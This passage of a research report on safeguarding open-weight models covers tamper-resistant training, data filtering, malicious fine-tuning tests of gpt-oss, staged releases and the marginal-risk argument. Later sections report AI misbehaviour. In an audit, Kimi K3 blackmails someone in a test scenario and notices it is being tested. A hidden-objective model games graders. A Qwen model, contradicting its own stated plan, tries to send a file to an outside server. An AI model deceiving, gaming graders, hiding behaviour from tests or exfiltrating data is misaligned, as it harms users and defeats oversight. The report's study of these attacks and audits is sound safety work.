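attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated retraining, and L_safe is low if those weights are still safe. E is the average over the attacks. L_keep is low if, before any attack, the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal states on that text have changed little. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts. The objective has two levels because attack(θ) is the result of training. The simulated attacker changes the weights to get better at hazardous text (the inner level), while the developer looks for starting weights from which the attacker makes no progress (the outer level).

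The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly, the attacker did badly for the first few steps and then recovered. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about the next token:

H = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

H is highest when the model gives every token v the same probability p(v). The developer rewards the model for keeping H high on hazardous text throughout the attack.

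The table shows the percentage of questions the 8-billion-weight Llama answered correctly. The questions come from a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, and guessing scores 25%. Figures after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No protection | Best older method, after retraining | TAR, before / after retraining | General knowledge, no protection / TAR |
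|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

TAR kept scores on hazardous questions close to guessing, which no older method did. It also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, and a developer that competes on test scores is unlikely to accept that.

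TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at hiding knowledge. After retraining, harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama. The quality of the TAR model's conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### When other people ran the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three attacks that TAR had reportedly withstood wholly or in part. Using the published model and the original code, they ran each attack five times and changed only the random order of the training examples. In the most successful run of each attack, the model's score on hazardous biology rose above 60%, close to an unprotected Llama's score. RepNoise, an earlier method from Rosati and colleagues, failed in much the same way. Results also varied when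 Qi and colleagues ran the same attack with different software or slightly different settings.

Even the wording around a question affected the score. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology test in the standard format, no better than guessing. It scored over 45% when the questions came in Llama's usual chat format and a person or another model graded its full answers.

Tamirisa and colleagues found the causes of some of these problems and corrected their paper. The data they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had included hazardous material, and a second version trained without it no longer had the weakness to chat formatting. A software bug had also made their test attacks present data in orders already used in training. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but unreliable at 1,000. The original paper had claimed resistance to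 as many as 5,000.

Average scores overstate the strength of a defence like this, because an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best one. If four in five attempts fail, someone who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Qi and colleagues would like developers to make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

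Retraining experiments cast doubt on the word "unlearning". A TAR-trained model's score on hazardous biology largely recovered after retraining on text that TAR was not meant to remove. A RepNoise-trained model went back to answering harmful questions after retraining on 100 harmless examples. Text that doesn't contain the information could not have restored it if it were gone, so the training had evidently made the knowledge hard to reach and left most of it in the weights.

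Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, show that the usual unlearning methods are also poor at preventing new learning. They began with a small Qwen model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors, and applied four unlearning methods to a few of those facts. Then they trained the model on other facts about the same authors. With one method, a score for how much of the material the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and with another it rose from 0.112 to 0.326. A low score at release was therefore a poor predictor of how fast the model would learn later.

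Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the attacked model exceeds a set limit of forbidden ability and is still useful for ordinary work. Without the second condition, an attacker who wrecked the model while teaching it one dangerous thing would count as successful. Their defence trains a disposable copy on forbidden material, notes which internal units change most, and then pushes those units in the real model into a range where training hardly affects them. In a preliminary experiment, blocking the most affected 10% of units reduced later learning by only 24%, so most of the learning must not depend on those units. Li and colleagues report that the full method beats older unlearning methods, but TAR's history is a good reason to wait until somebody else has tried to break it.

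Measuring only resistance to retraining may also be a mistake. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this an incomplete notion of tamper resistance because people who run their own copy of a model may not need to retrain it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer safeguard against methods needing fewer resources than retraining, and success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

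### Leaving the knowledge out

These methods all try to suppress something the model has already learned or could quickly learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if a model never trains on the material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons.

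The filter works in two stages. The first searches for terms on a list that another model compiled from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that assesses whether the text as a whole is a concern. The classifier is slower than a word search, but it processes fewer than one document in ten, and the whole filtering process used less than 1% as much computing as training. For their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. These must have included a lot of harmless biology, since the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents it checked from the final phase.

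The filtered models scored about as badly as guessing on the harder form of the biology test, in which they had to judge each answer separately. In other subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then retrained them on the hazardous documents, and the models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as the best protections added after pretraining had withstood. Retraining on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for harmless use, didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text.

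The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data would be harder to get. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and writing text that was actually dangerous would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such text an attacker would need.

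Even the most careful filtering of training text can't stop a model from using information it is given later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to do so, and combining it with filtering worked better than either protection alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. An attacker who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help, so the model adds less in that case. It may add more when it can find the paper by searching the web.

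It is unclear how far these results carry over to the models people worry about. The filtered models were small, had not been trained as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, and so might need more thorough filtering. They also report that filtering did little in one test on gpt-oss, and that developers often don't say in their model cards how much text they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

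### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 9.5 points

Moonshot tried filtering on a model about 400 times as large. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when the company announced them.

If the figures are right, the filtering had some effect. The model failed 19% of the tasks where it would otherwise have failed 9.5%, so the failure rate doubled. But attackers care about successes, and those fell by only about a tenth. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt were independent, two tries with the filtered model would succeed 96% of the time, more often than one try with the unfiltered version. (Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will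 go on lacking it.)

The number of tasks in the test also matters. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, so chance alone could explain a drop of 9.5 points. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 3 points, and the drop would be hard to dismiss as chance.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 on the same test, according to Colville, who writes about Chinese AI in the newsletter AI Under Heaven. The new model gained 48 points with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it, so filtering reduced the improvement by about a sixth. Moonshot explains that better general coding data also made the model better at hacking. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of dangerous ability but doesn't stop it while general coding skill keeps improving.

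This result is very different from the one in biology, where filtering left the models close to guessing. That is probably because a model that has never read how a particular virus spreads can't easily work it out from the rest of biology. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes an ability to read code closely and notice what its author overlooked, and Moonshot deliberately kept its model's general coding skills. Casper and colleagues had listed this as an unsolved problem, since attack and defence in computer security draw on much the same knowledge.

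The 9.5-point drop therefore supports the claim that Moonshot's model is somewhat worse at hacking than it could have been, but not that it lacks the ability. It was the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's own hacking tests, and the closed model Mythos 5 led it by only 3 points on one important benchmark, as Colville reports. The drop also doesn't show how quickly retraining could restore the missing skill.

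### Cannot and will not

Filtering, where it works, leaves a model unable to help with something, which is different from making it unwilling. Similarly, a locksmith's apprentice who hasn't yet learned to pick locks is no danger to the neighbours, but that inability isn't evidence that the apprentice is honest.

The filtered biology models used the hazardous text once they had it in front of them. Nobody had trained them to refuse, so this wasn't a failure of their training, but it does mean that their low scores had been evidence only of ignorance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model, refused no questions on safety grounds in Artificial Analysis's hacking tests, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models refused some. Moonshot had reduced the model's skill but apparently left it willing to use what remained.

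The evidence so far is discouraging about shaping a model's character in the same way, by removing cruel or toxic text from its training data. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on cleaner text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that models learn facts and tendencies differently. A precise fact appears in few documents, and a model that is never trained on them won't know it. A tendency to be rude, or to go along with whatever a user asks, requires no precise knowledge, so removing some documents doesn't prevent it. A model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They offer this as speculation, though it fits TAR's results, where knowledge was much easier to protect than refusals.

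The claim that filtering can support looks like the wider alignment claim with a different score in it:

C(θ′) ≤ c for every θ′ that someone can reach from θ at cost b or less

C measures a dangerous ability, and c is the highest level of it that the developer considers tolerable. For the filtered biology models, the tests support such a claim up to a b of roughly 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, provided that nobody supplies the missing text in the prompt and that no better attack exists. This is probably the most useful claim a developer can offer someone worried about the release, because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the weights. But it concerns only the model's knowledge, and would be equally true of a model that routinely lied to its users. A developer who has only filtered the data should therefore say that the model lacks the knowledge to do certain things,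 and should not call it "aligned".

### Honest people who want to retrain

People often publish weights so that others can change the model. Tse and colleagues mention languages with few speakers online, regional needs and specialised professional work, all of which a developer may have no commercial reason to serve. A model that resisted every change would be useless for these purposes. Li and colleagues' definition of a protected model allows such a model, since it requires only that the model still be good at ordinary tasks on the day of release. Rosati and colleagues' condition that people should still be able to train a model for harmless purposes would rule it out.

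TAR can meet that condition when the purpose is far enough from the protected subject. When Tamirisa and colleagues retrained their biology-protected model on economics, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they warn that if an honest user's data happens to include the kind of text that TAR protects against, the retrained model may perform poorly in general. This could affect a hospital laboratory, for example, because its records would be hard to keep free of infectious diseases. Qi and colleagues found that the second TAR model was overly cautious with harmless biology questions even before retraining.

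Filtering is easier on most honest users, because a filtered model can be trained further like any other. It burdens the people who need what was left out. A vaccine laboratory can put the missing papers in the prompt, or retrain the model on them at its own expense. Security work has no such workaround, because a company looking for holes in its own software needs the same skill as an attacker looking for a way in. Moonshot says that open models help organisations inspect and secure their software, but if its filtering made the model less useful to attackers, it presumably made it less useful to those organisations too.

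A protection could in principle resist harmful retraining and allow the rest, but it would have to distinguish them by the training examples alone, because the training steps contain no information about who chose the examples. A laboratory studying how influenza spreads between mammals and a group hoping to make it spread faster would start with many of the same papers.

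## What a developer can test before giving the weights away

A developer can't stop strangers from retraining its model for harm once the weights are public, but it can do the same retraining privately before release and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Since then, government institutes have tested an open model days before its weights came out, and Z.ai has held weights back for two weeks of checks.

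### OpenAI's harmful copies of gpt-oss

A developer testing for the worst case first has to define the attacker. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes one who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, so the attacker could spend roughly as much on computing as the original training cost.

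The researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on difficult science questions. They also trained it to be as skilled as possible in either biology or hacking. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and expert material. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's risk framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research itself, but gpt-oss was so far from the danger level there that the researchers didn't try to train it for that.

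In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Testing that directly would mean helping novices create such threats, so OpenAI used four sets of questions about steps where such a project might fail.

| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against OpenAI's closed o3 | Against open models |
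|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on how someone might create a threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people seldom write down | 80% for a consensus of experts | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
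| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

On the long questions, the downloadable version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned nothing about this ability, which is a good reason to test a retrained copy too.

The one-point lead over o3 means little. OpenAI ran the experiment on a near-final version of the model, and in the model card, which covers the release version, o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests for OpenAI. On those, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

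The copy retrained for hacking did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the copy still finished three points behind o3. The original had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were due to a lack of general competence, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach and guessing. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks unaided.

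An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. Somebody searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but somebody attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

OpenAI's safety advisers placed the retrained gpt-oss below "High". They had a convenient comparison in o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level and which did better than the retrained model on nearly everything.

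### What METR was allowed to review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR calls the scope of its review intentionally narrow. Its suggestions had to concern catastrophic risk and ways of measuring or bringing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had rehearsed the method, but it did not test gpt-oss.

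METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI adopted most of the urgent ones. It fixed and reran ProtocolQA, which had overstated performance in an earlier version, and added training data in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly, showed how scores changed with more attempts, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of knowledge. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight, with five of the urgent ones implemented and one partly addressed.

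OpenAI only partly addressed what was probably METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model "High", such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole, and later that it also has internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance. It didn't tell METR what those thresholds are or how it chose them. Outsiders can see that the retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to being classified as "High".

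According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so the result may have been close and may have depended largely on that one set of 108 questions. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that nothing else measured the same skill.

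METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and it published its complaint about the thresholds, so the arrangement evidently left some room for criticism. On the whole, METR's review supports OpenAI's method, but it isn't an independent finding that gpt-oss was safe to release.

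### How the result can go out of date

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss maliciously, and the model stayed below the High threshold. This shows that an attacker could get at least as much out of the model as OpenAI did, but the best possible attack might get more. The result is evidence about the most anyone could do with the model only because OpenAI's team was probably better than most attackers and still didn't reach the threshold.

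The researchers list several limitations that may have held back their results. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results by splitting an attack among several cooperating copies of a model. They also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining text.

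METR points out another gap in OpenAI's threat model, which excludes the case where a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for honest reasons and then publishes its weights. The start-up could have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and a criminal could download its version for free and have a model that nobody had tested.

Z.ai has since shown how much a skilled team can add to an existing model. It announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3*, the later model's card, states that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. OpenAI had found that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, so a reader of its paper might have expected a much smaller rise.

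The comparison isn't exact, because Z.ai knows its own model better than an attacker would and may have spent more than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could. Still, anyone who used GLM-5.2's June score to predict what could be made from its weights would have been off by 30 points within two months.

### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model's hacking on the 23rd, so Moonshot could read it while it could still withhold the weights. The agencies had no power to stop the release, and they set no pass mark. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 only after that model's weights had been public for three weeks.

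K3 was well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 completed the attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

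K3 was also clearly ahead of other open models. GLM-5.2, the best of them at hacking in June, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average, compared with step 17 for K3. One complete attack in ten is a large change from August 2025, when neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could get through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided, although those networks were different.

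The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might have found it more useful than a model that was better at hacking but refused to help.

This was a much less demanding test than OpenAI's. The agencies report no results for a retrained copy, and they ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. K3 was already willing to help, so removing refusals would have changed little, but further training for hacking might have made a considerable difference, as it apparently did for GLM.

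A good score for the safeguards would also have been weak evidence of safety after release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but noted that this doesn't stop people who host the model themselves.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model card, Z.ai says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

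The vetted security partners that Tse and colleagues mention tested the model during those two weeks. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

A delay gives the developer time to find a reason not to publish, and it can give defenders time to look for holes in their own software before attackers get the same tool. Two weeks is short for either purpose, since a large company can take longer than that to install a fix it already has. Z.ai also set the length of the delay when it announced the tests, so it presumably expected the model to pass. The model card includes GLM-5.3's hacking scores but omits what the security partners found, what Z.ai changed as a result, and what finding would have led it to withhold the weights.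 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests could have stopped the release.

### Green, yellow and red releases

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip the model's safeguards or train it for harm, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the model reaches a level of risk that the developer considers unacceptable, such as a certain level of help with biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

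To place a model in a zone, the developer weighs where people will run it, who might misuse it and what a skilled person with the weights could make it do. It then considers whether society could absorb the resulting harm. The same weights could therefore belong in the red zone today and the green zone in two years, if enough hospitals and power companies improve their security. Tse and colleagues recommend judging these factors together but give no formula for combining them, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

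The yellow zone is awkward for open weights because vetting and gated access work only until the weights are public. If a staged release ends in full publication, the developer needs reason to think that the model is green by then, including in its uncensored versions. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release but don't assign it to a zone. Z.ai followed the framework closely if the partners' tests showed that even an uncensored GLM-5.3 posed an acceptable risk, but it published a yellow model if they showed only that the released version behaved well.

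If a developer wrongly places a model in the green zone and publishes its weights, it can't undo the release. If it later moves the model to the red zone, it can only help others prepare.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers seldom claim that an open model adds no danger at all. They more often claim that it adds very little, and the argument goes like this:

1. A developer should judge a release by the harm it adds to what people could already do.
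2. People can already get nearly as much dangerous help from existing models and tools as they could get from this model after retraining it for harm.
3. So the release adds little harm.
4. The benefits of the release are greater than that small harm.
5. So the developer may publish the weights.

The first premise is sensible. Without some comparison with what is already available, a developer would have to withhold a model for repeating what anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI was also fairly cautious about the second premise, because it compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals it had not retrained. Retraining the rivals too would probably have made gpt-oss's lead look smaller.

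But the comparison depends on when a developer makes it. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open rival, and the retrained gpt-oss generally beat it in SecureBio's tests. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with its retrained model. This strengthened its case for a small marginal risk within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

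If a rule limits only how much risk each release adds, the total risk can still grow large. Suppose a test measures, out of 100, how much a retrained model helps a novice build a weapon, and the best model people can download scores 40. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points more than the last. Every release complies with a rule that it may add at most 5 points, but the tenth model scores 80. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the series after the fifth release.

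| Release | Best model already public | New model | Points added | Rule of at most 5 points | Fixed limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 2 | 44 | 48 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 5 | 56 | 60 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |
| 10 | 76 | 80 | 4 | Publish | Withhold |

All ten developers report truthfully what they added, but together they have doubled the score, possibly without noticing. OpenAI reports that some of its evaluations have margins of error several points wide. With a margin of 5 points, each developer could report no clear difference from the previous model.

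Where the argument went wrong depends on how harm relates to the score. Perhaps a novice using a model that scores 60 always fails at the last step of the task, while one using a model that scores 64 succeeds. Then the sixth release did enormous harm, and step 3 of the argument was false for it, because a 4-point increase in score added more than a small amount of harm. A developer who could measure harm directly would have caught this, but before a release developers have only scores.

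Harm may instead rise smoothly, with each release adding only a little. Each developer's conclusion may then be right for its own decision, given what the others have done. If the sixth developer holds back, a seventh will probably publish something similar a few months later. This is the best defence of the marginal argument, and it is quite strong for a single company with many rivals. But the argument is a poor guide for a government or an industry body, which can set one rule for all ten developers and has to care about the total harm.

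OpenAI acknowledges that a run of small steps could take open models to dangerous levels without anyone noticing, so it advises developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing cumulative trends from time to time.

Actual releases don't always come in small steps. Z.ai reports ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3, all released within about ten weeks. The agencies' scores for the first two are almost identical to Z.ai's, but the GLM-5.3 score is Z.ai's own. K3 raised the best open-model score in this series by 7.8 points, and GLM-5.3 raised it by another 22.2, which is more than a marginal increase.

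Yet two closed models in Z.ai's table scored above 76, so GLM-5.3 added nothing when compared with all existing models. That comparison is fair only if attackers can use the closed models freely. OpenAI made roughly this assumption in biology, where it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what people might get out of a closed model by tricking it. This gives a reasonable upper estimate, but it ignores the filters and account checks that restrict access to a closed model.

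### What these tests leave out about a model's goals

OpenAI's experiment supports roughly this claim: in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b was still below a stated level of dangerous ability in biology and hacking after a strong team with a budget of millions of dollars had retrained it. The claim would be very useful if the thresholds were published.

A claim based on misuse testing, like one based on data filtering, doesn't show whether the model is honest. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before measuring anything, which is the right way to estimate misuse but necessarily discards whatever good dispositions the refusals expressed. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control (a model acting against the people running it) out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Disposition matters in these tests mainly because it can distort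 the results. As they note, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that held back for that reason would seem less capable than it is.

A developer can test dispositions separately before release, though the results are much less stable. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) noted that the British and American assessment had covered K3's abilities but not its intentions, which he then tried to test. He ran the model on Moonshot's service with its chain of thought and Moonshot's filter on, then ran the published weights through another company with both off. In an invented situation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, it did so 4% of the time in the first set-up and 22 to 26% in the second. Its score for honesty under pressure fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

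Agarwal works alone and published the audit himself, and because he changed several things at once, nobody can tell which mattered. In all 100 episodes that he read by hand, K3 wrote that it was being tested, so it could behave differently again when it doesn't suspect a test. But the second set-up is closer to what a downloader has. A developer that measured honesty only on its own service, with its own filter running, would publish a score for a system that downloaders don't get.

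## Whether outsiders can check the claim and mend the faults

Agarwal could test Kimi K3's honesty without Moonshot's filter because Moonshot had published the weights. Supporters of open models count this kind of scrutiny as a safety benefit, and in July 2026 much of the American AI industry signed a letter making that case. Dario Amodei didn't sign it, and he published a reply three days later.

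### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July, while officials in Washington were discussing how to respond to Kimi K3. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort. The signatories argue that open models increase transparency and let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They cite open-source software as evidence that openness can be more secure than secrecy. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

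In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. He doesn't accept that they "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. He also thinks open weights may make serious alignment problems riskier, because nobody can withdraw the weights and it is hard to add guardrails or monitor use. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for hacking, biological and alignment risks, and would use the results to judge how much riskier open models are. He acknowledges that new training methods might make open models safer.

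The two sides disagree less than the word "necessarily" suggests. The signatories write only that AI safety "may depend on giving more people the ability to test and strengthen" models. Amodei doesn't deny that researchers can learn more about a model when they have its weights, but he doubts that they will turn this knowledge into safeguards that work on open models, or that defenders will gain more than attackers from the same access. Some people at open developers share part of his worry. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher told a panel at a Chinese internet conference in November that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and that the company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

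Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors people need to run downloaded models, and the letter's signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing. Early signatories also include Meta and Mistral, which publish open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was heading towards a possible trillion-dollar stock market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Amodei denies this and opposes a ban, which would have protected his company from competition. Google and OpenAI also make most of their AI money from closed models, so their signatures are slightly better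 evidence of conviction than Nvidia's, though signing committed them to nothing.

### What researchers can do with the weights

Customers of a hosted service can usually test a model only by sending prompts and reading the answers. Tse and colleagues note that such tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and recommend audits with full access to the weights.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a direct test of this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed automatic graders would reward, even where users wouldn't want it. For instance, the model had learned that graders rewarded chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about the objective then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause. The three teams with the weights and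 the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

This is good evidence that a model can have a disposition that outsiders will miss if they only talk to it. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, while most people who download an open model have only the weights. The result doesn't show how well the teams would have done in that situation. Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3-7B is closer to it. He had to alter the model's internal states to learn that it could lose its refusals and still tell right from wrong.

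An auditor needs the weights for such work, but the rest of the public doesn't. A closed developer could give chosen researchers access, and Tse and colleagues recommend arrangements like this for risky models. But the developer then chooses who looks and on what terms. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Agarwal could publish his audit of K3 without anyone's approval, and anyone who doubts his results can run the same weights.

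### The Qwen model that tried to contact Beijing

Many companies download open models because they believe a model running on their own servers can't send their data elsewhere. The AI company Cohere questioned this belief in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026. Cohere had run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a new model from Alibaba, in a sealed test environment and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model surveyed its host computer and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its chain of thought that it would use no tools.

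The test environment had no internet connection, so the file never left it. On a developer's laptop, the request could have reached the server. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but it calculated that there could be as many as 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million agent actions in that time.

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as an alternative to models like Qwen, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Colville reports that several other companies soon reproduced the findings and added to them, and that each thought an accident more likely than a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that someone planted deliberately. None of them ruled out a backdoor. The security firm Zenity Labs found no clear trigger for related requests to a server in Singapore, whereas a planted behaviour would typically have one. It traced those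 requests no further back than the Qwen3.8 family. The testing company Vals AI noted that many of the Singapore requests involved hallucination.

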